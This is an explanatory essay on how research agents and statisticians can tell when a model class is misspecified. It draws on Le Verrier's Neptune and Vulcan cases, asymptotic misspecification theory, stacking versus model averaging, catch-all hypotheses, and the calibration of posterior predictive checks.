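# How AI research agents can detect that their modelling framework is wrong

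## What it means for a modelling framework to be wrong

A scientific model is a set of equations, or a computer program, that turns stated assumptions into predicted data. Most models contain parameters, which are numbers that the theory leaves open and a researcher sets by comparing predictions with measurements. In a simple model of a falling ball, gravity is the only force on the ball. The parameters are the strength of gravity, the release height and the starting speed, and each choice of values gives a different model. A modelling framework, or model class, is the set of all models that a researcher can reach by changing only the parameter values.

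Now suppose that the ball is a table-tennis ball and that air resistance slows it. The model has no parameter for air resistance, so no choice of parameter values reproduces the fall. Statisticians call a model class misspecified when no member of it describes the process that produced the data. A fitting program will still return the best-fitting member. That member may even fit well over a short drop, because a value for gravity that is somewhat too low compensates for the missing drag. The error becomes noticeable only when someone drops the ball from a greater height.

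Strictly speaking, nearly every model class is misspecified. Blei (2011), in *Posterior Predictive Checks*, repeats George Box's maxim that all models are approximations. In practice, researchers call a framework wrong when its mismatch with the data is larger than measurement error can explain and matters for the question they are asking.

When a model's prediction misses, a researcher can respond by tuning (moving to another model in the same class) or by revision (changing the class, for instance by adding a term for drag). Following Box, Blei divides model building into estimation (finding parameter values on the assumption that the model is true), criticism (confronting the model with data to see where it fails) and revision. He says that statisticians know how to do estimation but need guidance on criticism and revision. Estimation cannot replace criticism because it assumes the model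 is true.

This matters for research agents, which are language models that work in a loop with tools to plan experiments, run them and interpret the results. An agent with a simulator, a fitting routine and a score to improve can always try another set of parameter values, and each small gain in the score looks like progress. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how AI systems predict their surroundings, ranks these systems by what they can do with a model. Systems at the lowest level predict the next step, those at the next level simulate long sequences of actions, and those at the top revise the model itself. According to the survey, an agent should start revising its model when its predictions fail systematically and re-planning within the existing structure doesn't help. This trigger is sensible, but it assumes that the agent can distinguish such failures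 from prediction errors with other causes.

### Rival explanations of a misfit

Early in the twentieth century, the French physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem argued that no hypothesis yields a prediction by itself. The physicist also needs auxiliary hypotheses, which are assumptions about the instruments, the surroundings and anything else that might affect the result, and which are not themselves under test. A failed prediction therefore shows that the tested hypothesis or at least one auxiliary hypothesis is false, but not which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* stresses that this is an everyday problem in scientific practice, because several repairs often look reasonable at once.

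For someone fitting a model to data, the candidates come down to six.

| Explanation | How to rule it out |
|---|---|
| Noise in the measurements | Repeat or re-analyse the measurements. Random error scatters and averages away; a real fault keeps its sign and shape. |
| A coding or numerical error | Run the program on a case with a known answer, or compute the same quantity by an independent route. |
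| Poor parameter values | Refit from several starting points. If the best fit still leaves a pattern larger than the measurement error, tuning has run out. |
| Data that cannot determine the parameters | Look for very different parameter values that fit equally well, then collect data on which their predictions differ. |
| A false auxiliary assumption | Test the assumption with evidence that does not depend on the model in doubt. |
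| A wrong framework | Find a repair inside the framework that correctly predicts an observation nobody used in making the repair. |

The list is ordered roughly by effort, and it makes sense to start at the top because re-running a program takes much less work than replacing a theory of gravity. The last entry also differs in kind, because suspicion of the framework grows mainly as an agent rules out the other explanations.

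A model can give badly wrong results even when the theory behind it is sound. In 1839 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier examined Gustave de Pontécoulant's formulas for the slow changes in the planets' orbits. He reported errors of up to 40,000 times the size of the numbers themselves, according to *Des premiers travaux de Le Verrier à la découverte de Neptune* (Laskar, 2017). He checked the formulas by setting the time to zero, which should have returned the known present orbits, but the results were nothing like them. The errors were in the arithmetic, not in Newton's theory.

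The other case is Lexell's comet, which astronomers had observed for four months in 1770. Le Verrier found that this was too short a time to determine the orbit, because a continuous family of orbits fitted the observations about equally well. On one of these orbits, which fitted as well as the least-squares solution, the comet might later have hit Jupiter. The theory and arithmetic were sound and the fit was good, but any single orbit chosen from the family could have given a badly wrong forecast.

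### Neptune and Vulcan

Le Verrier is better known for two larger problems, which he attacked with the same method and with opposite results.

William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781. Astronomers then found that observers had recorded it as a star as far back as 1690, which gave them more than a century of positions. Alexis Bouvard, who drew up the tables of its motion, could not fit one orbit to both the old and new observations. By the 1840s the planet was about 50 to 100 arcseconds from its predicted position (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree).

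*The contrivance of Neptune* (Krajnović, 2016) reviews the explanations astronomers proposed for why Uranus strayed from its predicted path. Bouvard blamed the old observations, but newer observations soon disagreed with his tables too. A comet might have struck Uranus near the time of its discovery, but a single blow could not explain a continuing change. Neither a resisting medium nor a massive moon fit the century of data. That left an unseen planet, or a law of gravity that changes at great distances from the Sun.

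Le Verrier first checked the ordinary explanations. He recalculated the pull of Jupiter and Saturn, which reduced the discrepancy but left it well above the errors of observation. He also re-analysed the old sightings and selected 262 modern ones. He wrote that one should consider changing the law of gravitation only after exhausting every other cause. He then assumed an eighth planet and worked backwards from the disturbance to the planet's orbit and mass. Including this planet reduced the discrepancies to a few arcseconds for both old and new observations. Johann Galle in Berlin received Le Verrier's letter on 23 September 1846 and found the planet that night, 52 arcminutes from the predicted position, which is less than twice the width of the full Moon.

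Le Verrier put Neptune's mean distance from the Sun at 36.15 times the Earth's, with limits of 35.04 and 37.90, but the true figure is 30.11. His mass for the planet was about twice the real one. Benjamin Peirce of Harvard called the discovery a happy accident, though he later accepted that Neptune did account for the motion of Uranus. Laskar reports that Le Verrier defended his work by arguing that the two errors compensated, since a planet placed too far away exerts the right pull if it is also too heavy. Galle needed the planet's direction to find it, and no other error could have compensated for a mistake in that. Krajnović adds that the predicted orbit ran close to the real one around the time of the discovery. Le Verrier had changed the right assumption and still got several of the numbers wrong, so errors in fitted values are weak evidence against the structure of the model that produced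 them.

Whether adding Neptune counts as tuning or revision depends on what the model class includes. If the class contains exactly seven planets, no choice of masses and orbits fits the observed motion of Uranus, and the class is misspecified. If the number of planets is open, adding Neptune is just another setting within Newton's theory. Anyone who claims that a framework is wrong therefore has to state what the framework holds fixed.

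Mercury looked like the same problem. The point of its orbit nearest the Sun, the perihelion, slowly moves round, and the other planets account for most but not all of that motion. Berche and Medina (2024), in *The advance of Mercury's perihelion*, give the modern account, as seen from the Earth:

| Contribution | Arcseconds per century |
|---|---|
| Slow turning of the Earth's own axis | 5025.65 |
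| Venus | 277.86 |
| Jupiter | 153.58 |
| Earth | 90.04 |
| Other planets and the Sun's slight flattening | 10.03 |
| Newtonian total | 5557.18 ± 0.85 |
| Observed | 5599.74 ± 0.41 |
| Unexplained | 42.56 ± 0.94 |

The unexplained part is under one per cent of the observed motion, but it is about 45 times its own uncertainty, so it is not noise. Le Verrier first estimated it in 1859, at 38 arcseconds per century. When he added this to the perihelion's motion, theory agreed to within a second with all 21 of the precisely timed passages of Mercury across the Sun's disc that he had, made between 1697 and 1848. *Empirical Foundations of Relativistic Gravity* records that the American astronomer Simon Newcomb raised the figure to 42.95 in 1882.

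Adding a number to the tables described the anomaly without explaining it. Le Verrier first considered changing a parameter. If Venus were one tenth heavier, it would account for Mercury's unexplained motion, but it would also change the tilt of the Earth's axis by more than observation allowed, so he rejected the idea. He then proposed an unseen planet inside Mercury's orbit or, because nobody had seen one there, a swarm of smaller bodies. When a country doctor named Edmond Lescarbault reported a dark spot crossing the Sun, Le Verrier travelled to question him and was convinced. The planet was named Vulcan. Le Verrier adjusted its orbit to fit further reports and predicted when it would next cross the Sun. When no planet appeared, he adjusted the orbit again. According to *New effective theories of gravitation and their phenomenological consequences* (2021), Newcomb gave strong arguments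 against all the proposals for extra matter in that region. Astronomers still kept searching during eclipses until 1908.

Others tried changing the law of gravity. Asaph Hall showed that gravity falling off with distance to the power 2.00000016, instead of 2, would account for Mercury's motion. Berche and Medina note that the same exponent made the results for the other planets worse.

Einstein's general theory of relativity resolved the matter in 1915. It replaces Newton's force with the curvature of space and time, and for an orbit with half-length $a$ and eccentricity $e$ it gives an extra advance per revolution of

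$$\Delta\varphi = \frac{6\pi G M}{c^2 a(1-e^2)},$$

where $G$ is the gravitational constant, $M$ the mass of the Sun and $c$ the speed of light. For Mercury this is about 5 × 10⁻⁷ radians per orbit, and over some 415 orbits a century it adds up to 43 arcseconds. Astronomers had measured every quantity in the formula for other reasons, which left nothing to adjust. Vulcan, by contrast, had a free mass and a free distance. Pogossian (2022), in *Vulcan and anomalous displacement of Mercury's perihelion*, returned to the hypothesis and optimised the planet's orbit to account for the anomaly. With that much freedom, matching a single number is weak evidence that the planet exists.

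### Why no fixed rule works

Someone who revised the framework at every stubborn misfit would have changed the law of gravity in 1846 to fit the orbit of Uranus, and would have had no reason to look for Neptune. Mercury's orbit did require a new theory of gravity. Vulcan, the planet proposed to explain it, does not exist, so someone who never revised the framework would have kept searching for it. Newton's theory was false in both cases, but its error was negligible for Uranus's orbit and measurable for Mercury's, which is much closer to the Sun.

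Le Verrier's policy was to change the law of gravitation only after exhausting every other explanation. There is always another explanation to try, so the policy sets no point at which to change the law, though it sounds like a reasonable compromise. If astronomers can't find a predicted planet, there may be a ring of asteroids instead, and if they can't find the asteroids, those may be too small to see. Duhem trusted scientists' good sense to decide when to give up a hypothesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses Neptune and Vulcan to argue that good sense is little help here. It is hard to disagree, since Le Verrier predicted both planets with the same skill and an unseen planet was a good guess in 1859, yet only Neptune existed.

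The philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed judging a change to auxiliary assumptions by whether it predicts a new fact that is then confirmed. The Neptune hypothesis passed this test on the first night of searching, while the Vulcan hypothesis failed repeatedly and was adjusted after each failure. The other repairs for Mercury caused errors elsewhere: a heavier Venus led to wrong predictions for the Earth's tilt, and Hall's exponent led to wrong predictions for the other planets. These failures did not prove Newton's theory wrong, but they made a fault in it more likely with each decade, long before anyone had a replacement.

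### Noticing, naming and acting

"Detecting that the framework is wrong" covers three abilities: noticing that the misfit is real and that tuning will not remove it, naming the false assumption, and acting on this by changing the model or the next experiment.

Le Verrier skilfully isolated a discrepancy of 38 arcseconds a century in Mercury's motion from observations spanning 150 years. He then attributed it to the wrong cause and pursued that explanation energetically. Hall came closer, since he correctly placed the fault in the law of gravity, but he proposed the wrong replacement.

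The weak point in the search for Neptune was acting on the diagnosis. Le Verrier had published the right diagnosis by June 1846 but struggled to persuade observers to look. James Challis in Cambridge did search, and Krajnović recounts that he recorded Neptune three times without recognising it. When Challis compared his star lists for 4 and 12 August, he stopped at the 39th star, satisfied that his method worked, and so didn't reach Neptune, which was 49th.

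A research agent can fail at the same points. It may report a good score and never examine the residuals, the differences between data and prediction. It may see that the residuals follow a pattern but attribute it to noise. Or it may write in its log that the simulator has no term for drag, then start another search over values of gravity. How often agents write that something is wrong and how often they then change their approach are separate measurements.

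## Why better fitting cannot reveal a wrong framework

An agent that fits a drag-free model to the falling table-tennis ball can respond to its doubts by collecting more data. After ten thousand drops it will have an estimate of gravity with a tiny stated error, and the estimate will still be too low. The problem is general, and the argument for it has three premises:

1. Fitting compares the members of a class only with one another.
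2. As data accumulate, the fit settles on the member closest to the true process, however far away that member is.
3. The stated uncertainty measures how sharply the data separate the members, so it shrinks whether the class is right or wrong.

If all three hold, a precise estimate is no evidence for the framework that produced it.

### The closest wrong model

Bayesian inference multiplies the prior probability of each member of the class by its likelihood, which is the probability that the member gives to the observed data. It then rescales the results to add up to one, which gives the posterior probabilities. If every member had given the data a probability a million times smaller, the posterior would be the same. Kruschke (2013), in *Posterior predictive checks can and should be Bayesian*, writes that the posterior only shows which parameter values are "less bad". Maximum likelihood picks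 the member with the highest likelihood, so it also only compares members with each other.

The usual measure of how far a model lies from the truth is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the true process gives data $y$ the probability density $f(y)$ and the model gives it $g(y)$, the divergence is

$$D(f\,\|\,g)=\int f(y)\log\frac{f(y)}{g(y)}\,dy=\mathbb{E}_f[\log f(y)]-\mathbb{E}_f[\log g(y)].$$

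The Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true density to the model's density is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. It equals a term that depends only on the true density, minus the model's long-run average log-likelihood. Raising that average therefore lowers the divergence by the same amount. But the first term is unknown because the true density is unknown, so an agent can tell that its model is getting closer to the truth but not how far away it remains.

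Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that under certain conditions the posterior ends up confined to the parameter values with the smallest divergence from the true distribution. White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, proved the counterpart for maximum likelihood, that the estimate converges to a well-defined limit even though the model is wrong. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, extended the Bayesian result to classes with infinitely many parameters, so making a model more flexible does not by itself avoid the problem. They assumed independent observations, while Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, dealt with dependent ones.

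Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, put the result in one line. After $n$ observations the posterior is roughly

$$p(\theta\mid y_1,\dots,y_n)\approx p(\theta)\,e^{-n\,(d(\theta)-d^*)},$$

where $d(\theta)$ is the divergence per observation of the member with parameter value $\theta$, and $d^*$ is the smallest divergence in the class. Only the difference between the two appears. A class whose best member is nearly perfect and a class whose best member is hopeless can produce the same posterior.

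The posterior may never settle on one model. Suppose the model class contains only a coin that lands heads 40% of the time and one that lands heads 60% of the time, while the real coin is fair. Both models are equally far from the truth, so the posterior keeps swinging between them forever, at times putting almost all its probability on one and at times on the other.

A researcher can still examine the residuals, the part of the data that the best fit leaves unexplained, as Le Verrier did with Mercury. But judging them requires a standard from outside the fit, such as a known measurement error. If the noise level is a free parameter, the fitting program can raise it until it matches the size of the residuals.

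### One hundred alternating tosses

Suppose an agent records 100 coin tosses that strictly alternate between heads and tails. Its framework treats the tosses as independent, each with the same unknown probability $p$ of heads. The likelihood is $p^{50}(1-p)^{50}$, which is highest at $p=0.5$, and the standard error is $\sqrt{0.5\times0.5/100}=0.05$. With 10,000 alternating tosses, the standard error would be 0.005. Neither the estimate nor its standard error shows that the framework is wrong. Each toss determines the next, but the fitted model predicts the next toss no better than a guess.

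The likelihood depends on the number of heads but not on their order, so the about $10^{29}$ different sequences that contain 50 heads all yield the same estimate and standard error. The score doesn't reveal the problem either, because the best member assigns this sequence the same probability, $2^{-100}$ or about $8\times10^{-31}$, as every other sequence of 100 tosses, including those from a real fair coin.

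For alternating tosses the divergence per toss is $d(p)=-\tfrac12\log p-\tfrac12\log(1-p)$. Its minimum, at $p=0.5$, is $\log 2$, or one bit per toss, which is the most information a coin toss can carry. The divergence at $p=0.6$ is only 0.02 nats higher. After 100 tosses the likelihood of $p=0.6$ is 13% of the fair coin's, and after 1,000 it is about one 700-millionth. The agent becomes more and more certain that the coin is fair rather than biased, but it never detects the one-bit divergence, because that amount is common to every value of $p$ and cancels when the agent compares them.

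The standard error is wrong as well. It should measure how much the share of heads varies from one run of 100 tosses to the next, but every alternating run has exactly 50 heads. White showed that the standard tests are invalid when the model is misspecified, and he derived separate tests for misspecification. The estimate itself, however, is still right about the long-run share of heads. As Gelman and Shalizi point out, the damage from a wrong model can range from none to profound, depending on what the researcher wants to know.

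Counting the switches between heads and tails would give 99, whereas independent fair tosses give about 50. The course notes *Model Checking* list this count as a textbook predictive check.

### Enlarging the class

An obvious remedy is to use a larger class of models, in which the probability of heads depends on the previous toss. This class has one parameter for tosses after heads and another for tosses after tails, and independent tosses are the special case where the two are equal. Fitting this class to the alternating data reveals the pattern at once.

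The model works because someone thought of dependence on the previous toss. Suppose instead the coin keeps landing heads twice, then tails twice. The probability of heads is then about 0.5 after either heads or tails, so both parameters come out near 0.5. The agent would report that it had tested for dependence and found none, even though the sequence is as predictable as the first.

Gelman and Shalizi recommend enlarging models in this way, but they don't think it removes the problem. Even very flexible models contain assumptions, such as conditional independence, that are hard to defend except as approximations. They write that a prior covering every model compatible with what a researcher knows would be too messy to work with.

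### Comparing and averaging the models on a list

An agent could instead write down many separate models and use the data to choose among them. The usual tool is the Bayes factor, the ratio of the probabilities that two models give to the data, each averaged over the model's prior. For the alternating tosses, the agent could compare a fair coin with a coin of unknown bias $p$, with all values of $p$ equally likely beforehand. The Bayes factor favours the fair coin by 8 to 1 after 100 tosses and by 80 to 1 after 10,000. Starting from even odds, the agent would end up 99% sure of the fair-coin model, which is useless for predicting the next toss because, like the alternative, it treats the tosses as independent.

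Cross-validation, which hides each observation in turn and scores a prediction made from the rest, ranks the two in the same order. When the hidden toss is heads, the remaining tosses contain one more tails than heads, so the coin of unknown bias gives heads a probability of 0.495. The fair coin scores better because it gives heads a probability of 0.5.

The statisticians José Bernardo and Adrian Smith distinguished three settings for comparing a list of models. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017) defines them. In the M-closed setting, the true process is one of the listed models, although nobody knows which. In the M-complete setting, researchers can conceive of the true process but leave it off the list because it is too unwieldy. In the M-open setting, they know the true process is not on the list and cannot write it down.

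Bayesian model averaging combines the predictions of all listed models, weighted by their posterior probabilities. Yao and colleagues consider it appropriate in the M-closed setting. Outside that setting, it eventually gives all the weight to the listed model with the smallest divergence, which is Berk's result applied to whole models. According to *On the Improvement of Predictive Modeling Using Bayesian Stacking* (2024), available software typically assumes the M-closed setting by default, so an agent that calls such a package makes that assumption without stating it.

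Yao and colleagues prefer stacking, which chooses the weights that best predict held-out data. Stacking can give weight to several models and find a mixture that predicts better than any one of them, but it can only combine the models it is given. If all of those models ignore the order of the tosses, no mixture of them will capture the alternation.

In *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings*, Bhide, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tried both methods on statistical models written by an AI. They asked Qwen2.5 Coder 32B, a language model from 2024, for 250 candidate statistical programs for each of three tasks. The tasks were to predict US counties' expected annual losses from hurricanes, inland floods and wildfires. Each task had 20 counties for fitting and 10 for testing. The table lists the largest weights each method gave to individual programs.

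| Task | Model averaging | Stacking | Test score, averaging | Test score, stacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane | 1.000 | 0.759, 0.238, 0.003 | −5.983 | −5.999 |
| Inland flood | 1.000 | 0.588, 0.412 | −370.340 | −370.340 |
| Wildfire | 0.998 | 0.666, 0.334 | −177.922 | −177.897 |

Stacking spread the weight over two or three programs and predicted about as well as a weight of 1.000 on one program out of as many as 250, so the weight of 1.000 is not good evidence of a discovery. Stacking represents the agent's uncertainty more accurately. Neither set of scores shows whether any of the programs describes flood losses adequately, and Bhide and colleagues acknowledge that the mixture depends on the quality and diversity of the programs the language model wrote.

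### Reserving probability for "something else"

A Bayesian can also reserve some probability for "something else", in case the list of hypotheses is incomplete. The philosopher Abner Shimony called this the catch-all hypothesis in 1970. But updating requires a likelihood for every hypothesis, and "something else" does not assign a probability to any particular data.

In the coin example, suppose the agent assigns 99% probability to fair, independent tosses and 1% to "something else", and then sees the alternating sequence. If "something else" means strict alternation from a random start, the sequence has a likelihood of one half under it, and its posterior probability rises to nearly 100%. If the agent knows nothing about the alternative and spreads its probability evenly over all sequences, the posterior stays at 1%. If "something else" means pairs of heads and pairs of tails, the posterior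 drops to zero. The result depends on how the agent defines the catch-all, and an agent that knew the right definition could add it as an ordinary hypothesis instead.

Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New theory about old evidence*, describe a food inspector who tests five dishes for salmonella. She assumes that a dish has a 1% chance of infection in a careful kitchen and a 20% chance in a careless one. All five tests are positive. The probability of that result is $10^{-10}$ for the careful kitchen and $3.2\times10^{-4}$ for the careless one, so from even odds she becomes more than 99.9999% sure that the kitchen is careless. But both probabilities are very small, which prompts her to consider a third possibility, that the test strips are contaminated. Standard updating has no step for adding this hypothesis to the two she started with.

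Wenmackers and Romeijn propose to keep a catch-all hypothesis on the list but leave its prior and likelihood unspecified. This preserves the ratios between the probabilities of the named hypotheses, so the inspector can still say that the careless kitchen is about three million times as probable as the careful one, but can no longer say how probable either is. The statistician Dennis Lindley had defended a similar position in a discussion that *G.A. Barnard* (2017) reproduces. He would give the unnamed hypotheses a probability ε and reason within the remaining 1 − ε. George Barnard answered that ε might be anything up to 1.

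The philosopher Kyle Stanford's 2006 work on unconceived alternatives gives reasons to expect a large ε. He argued that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that the evidence of their time supported as well as the ones they held, and that later scientists accepted. Mercury's orbit is an example, since nobody in 1859 could have listed general relativity as an explanation.

de Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, objects that people can know a good deal about a catch-all without knowing what is in it. Someone whose friend loves experimental literature can reasonably expect a gift-wrapped book to be neither a novel nor a collection of poems. A physicist who has seen many theories fail can be confident that the current ones will fail too. This is a good reply to the claim that a catch-all can never have a sensible probability. It helps less with detection. A record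 of past failures gives an agent a reason to distrust its framework in general, but that reason is equally strong whether the tosses alternate or not.

### Can the checking itself be Bayesian?

Gelman and Shalizi conclude that the check has to come from outside Bayesian updating. They borrow the principal–agent problem from economics, in which someone relies on a representative whose interests may differ from their own. The "agent" is a program that updates probabilities within a fixed class of models and assumes that one of them is true. The "principal" is the scientist, who knows that the whole class may be wrong. To guard against this, the scientist uses what they call "non-Bayesian checking of Bayesian models", which means simulating data from the fitted model and looking for differences from the real data. Such a check can count against a model before anyone has an alternative, as Mercury's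 orbit counted against Newton's theory before general relativity explained it in 1915.

They had used such checks in their own work. In a model of US voting, income had the same effect on the vote in every state, but graphs of the survey data against the fitted curves showed that this was wrong. When the model allowed the effect to vary by state, the voting gap between rich and poor was much wider in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. They never calculated the probability that any of these models was true.

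Kruschke agrees that the posterior cannot expose a bad model class, but he disputes that the remedy must be non-Bayesian. He generated 50 data points from a gentle curve with occasional outliers and fitted a straight line with normally distributed noise. A statistic designed to measure curvature gave a tail probability of 0.116, too large to reject the line. He then fitted a larger model with a squared term and room for outliers. The squared term's coefficient was 0.231, with a 95% range of 0.201 to 0.258, well above zero. Next he invented a statistic for a supposed twist in the residuals and used it to "reject" the model that had generated the data, with a tail probability of 0.032. He advises writing a suspected pattern into a larger model and estimating it there. He adds that even noticing the pattern may be Bayesian, if human perception works by weighing familiar patterns against what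 a person sees.

Kruschke's examples are a good warning against hand-picked statistics, and an agent that can try hundreds of them in a minute needs that warning more than a person does. But he added the squared term after seeing the curve in a plot, and he grants that analysts are limited to the alternatives they can think of. So the two sides disagree mainly about what to do with a suspicion that the model is wrong. In both accounts, the suspicion comes from outside the fitted class of models.

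In *Rejoinder to discussion of ‘Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics’*, Gelman and Shalizi (2013) called Kruschke "perhaps correct" and asked how one would program an artificial intelligence to do data analysis. They thought inference would be no problem and could just about imagine a program that expanded its own models, but they could not see how it would compare real with simulated data unless it had a "homunculus" inside to judge the discrepancies. A language model is now an obvious candidate for that job, since it can examine a plot of residuals and suggest patterns that nobody wrote into the model class.

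## Predictive checks: comparing data with what the fitted model would produce

Gelman and Shalizi thought a program would need a homunculus to judge whether simulated data look like real data. Statisticians have reduced a good part of that judgement to arithmetic. The most common method is the posterior predictive check, which Gelman, Meng and Stern (1996) set out in *Posterior Predictive Assessment of Model Fitness via Realized Discrepancies*. It has four steps:

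1. Fit the model to the real data $y$, which gives a posterior distribution over the parameter values $\theta$.
2. Draw a value of $\theta$ from the posterior and simulate a dataset of the same size as the real one. Repeat this, say, 1,000 times. Each simulated dataset, or replicate, stands for what might happen if someone ran the same experiment again tomorrow.
3. Choose a test statistic $T$, a number that summarises some feature of the data, and compute it for the real data and for every replicate.
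4. See where the real value falls among the simulated ones.

The posterior predictive p-value puts a number on the last step:

$$p=P\big(T(y^{\text{rep}})\ge T(y)\mid y\big)=\int P\big(T(y^{\text{rep}})\ge T(y)\mid\theta\big)\,p(\theta\mid y)\,d\theta.$$

In practice, the posterior predictive p-value is the share of replicated datasets whose statistic is at least as large as the real data's. A value near 0 or 1 means the fitted model rarely produces data like the real data in this respect. The check adds little work to a Bayesian fit, and the same replicates can be used for any number of statistics.

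Simulation is useful because complex models seldom have a known threshold for acceptable misfit. Gelman and colleagues describe a brain-scan model fitted to counts in 22,464 detector bins. Its total misfit was about 30,000, and anything above about 23,000 was clearly too much. If an improved model reduced the misfit to 22,000 or 20,000, it would be hard to tell whether that was low enough. Fitting adjusts an entire image to the data, which should lower the misfit even if the model is wrong, and no standard formula gives the size of that effect.

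They also advise plotting the replicates. In one example they modelled death rates among insured people aged 35 to 64 with a curve that had to rise ever more steeply with age. An overall measure of misfit gave a p-value of 0.063, which many analysts would let pass. A plot showed that most replicates had too many deaths at the oldest ages, which pointed to an explanation that the p-value alone would not have suggested. The insurer had probably turned away older people in poor health, so the curve could be right for the general population but wrong for the company's customers.

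### Checking the alternating tosses

The 100 alternating coin tosses are a good test of predictive checks, because the fit gave no sign that anything was wrong. The framework again treats the tosses as independent, with the same unknown probability $p$ of heads. If all values of $p$ are equally likely beforehand, the replicates have 50 heads on average, with a standard deviation of 7. The real data also have 50 heads, and the p-value is 0.53, so the model fits very well when judged by the number of heads.

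The check can instead count runs, which are unbroken stretches of one face. The alternating sequence has 100 runs, each a single toss long. Random orderings of 50 heads and 50 tails have 51 runs on average, with a standard deviation of about 5, so the alternating sequence is nearly ten standard deviations above the mean. Only two of the roughly $10^{29}$ possible orderings have 100 runs. An agent would find none among its 1,000 replicates and should report a p-value below 0.001.

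The agent could find this without a rival theory of the coin, but it had to suspect that the order of the tosses might matter and choose the right statistic. A coin that keeps landing heads twice and then tails twice gives 50 runs in 100 tosses, almost exactly the expected number, so it passes the check. The length of the longest run would expose the pattern, because that length is 2 for this coin and averages about 7 in the replicates. Trying more statistics catches more faults, but not all of them.

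### Prior and posterior checks

George Box had proposed a different version of the check in 1980. Blei explains it by splitting the joint probability of data and parameters into two factors:

$$p(y,\theta)=p(\theta\mid y)\,p(y).$$

Box used the first factor, the posterior, for estimation and the second, the prior predictive distribution, for model criticism. The prior predictive distribution is the probability that the model and its prior together give to each possible dataset. Rescaling the posterior removes the second factor.

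Box's check draws parameter values from the prior. In 1984 Donald Rubin argued for drawing them from the posterior, so that the simulated data represent a repeat of the same study. Blei repeats Rubin's example of a drug trial, where a researcher may want to know whether a model fits the drugs in the trial or whether it would also fit new drugs from the same population. The posterior check suits the first, narrower question.

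The posterior check and Box's check can disagree sharply when the prior is vague. Gelman and colleagues imagine 100 measurements with a known standard deviation of 1 and an average of 5.1. The largest measurement, ignoring sign, is 8.1, and they use this as the test statistic. In the posterior check, the statistic exceeds 8.1 in 149 of 1,000 replicates, so the observed value is unremarkable. But if the prior allows the true mean to be anywhere between −100,000 and 100,000, most replicates in Box's check contain enormous numbers, and 8.1 looks far too small. Box's check has found a fault in the prior, even though that prior has almost no effect on the fitted model.

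Bayarri and Berger (2000) also complain, in *P Values for Composite Null Models*, that a poor prior can make an excellent model look suspect. An agent that sets wide default ranges for its parameters would see many such false warnings. But if it chose its prior carefully, a failed prior check could reveal a real conflict between what it knew and what it measured.

### Using the same data twice

The posterior check has its own weakness, because it uses the same data to fit the model that generates the replicates and to test that model. Suppose all 100 tosses come up heads. The posterior moves close to $p=1$, so the replicates are also almost all heads, and the p-value for the number of heads is 101/201, or 0.50. The check easily passes a result that would be very surprising from a fair coin, because $p$ was fitted to the number of heads.

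Bayarri and Berger found the same behaviour in a less obvious case. They modelled four measurements as draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and unknown spread, and used the distance of their average from zero as the statistic. The p-value never drops below 0.12, however far the average lies from zero, because measurements far from zero raise the estimated spread and the replicates then scatter almost as widely as the data.

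*Asymptotic Distribution of P Values in Composite Null Models* (Robins, van der Vaart and Ventura, 2000) shows when posterior predictive p-values are calibrated in large samples. If p-values are calibrated, all values between 0 and 1 are equally likely when the model is right, so a p-value below 0.05 occurs 5% of the time by chance. Posterior predictive p-values have this property if the statistic's expected value does not depend on the parameters. Otherwise, they cluster around 0.5, and collecting more data does not correct this.

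This explains the difference between the two coin statistics. The expected number of heads is $100p$, so adjusting $p$ can match any count. The expected number of runs is $1+198p(1-p)$, which has a maximum of 50.5 at $p=0.5$ and changes little near it. No value of $p$ can produce 100 runs on average, so adjusting $p$ cannot remove the excess.

Most statistics lie somewhere between these extremes. Robins and colleagues analyse measurements that follow a known pattern multiplied by an unknown parameter, while the statistic looks for a second pattern. Air resistance and gravity in the ball's short drop are a similar pair. The closer the correlation $\rho$ between the two patterns, the more of the second one the fit absorbs. Their formula converts a reported p-value into a calibrated one:

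$$p_{\text{cal}}=1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-p)}{\tau}\right),\qquad \tau^2=\frac{1-\rho^2}{1+\rho^2},$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a reported p-value of 0.25, it gives the following.

| Correlation between the patterns | Calibrated p-value |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.19 |
| 0.9 | 0.02 |
| 0.99 | about 10⁻¹¹ |

A p-value of 0.25 can be an ordinary result or overwhelming evidence against the model. Robins and colleagues compare interpreting it to choosing between swimming and skiing when told that the temperature is 30 degrees, but not whether that is Celsius or Fahrenheit. The check also loses power, the probability of rejecting a model that is wrong in a given way. As the correlation approaches 1, power falls towards zero even for faults that a calibrated check would detect 80% of the time.

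### Gelman's defence

Gelman accepts the mathematics but does not consider the result a defect. He writes in *Two simple examples for understanding posterior p-values* (2013) that all his models are false and that he could reject any of them with enough data. He therefore has no use for a test that rejects true models exactly 5% of the time. He wants to find where a model's predictions differ from the data, and he thinks a false model should pass a check on any feature it predicts well.

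In Gelman's first example, a single measurement has a known standard deviation of 1, and the prior puts most of its probability on true means within a few hundred of zero. The measurement is 500. The posterior predictive p-value is 0.486, while the recalibrated p-value is $3\times10^{-7}$. Gelman prefers the posterior predictive p-value because the posterior is centred almost exactly on 500 and will predict a repeat measurement well. Widening the prior would greatly change the recalibrated p-value but barely change the posterior.

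He acknowledges that his second example counts against his position. An analyst plans 1,000 measurements, obtains only 10, and tests whether the full set is skewed. The posterior check fills in the other 990 with values simulated from the model, so the completed dataset looks like the model's output almost regardless of the 10 real measurements. This makes the check useless, a problem that recalibration would fix.

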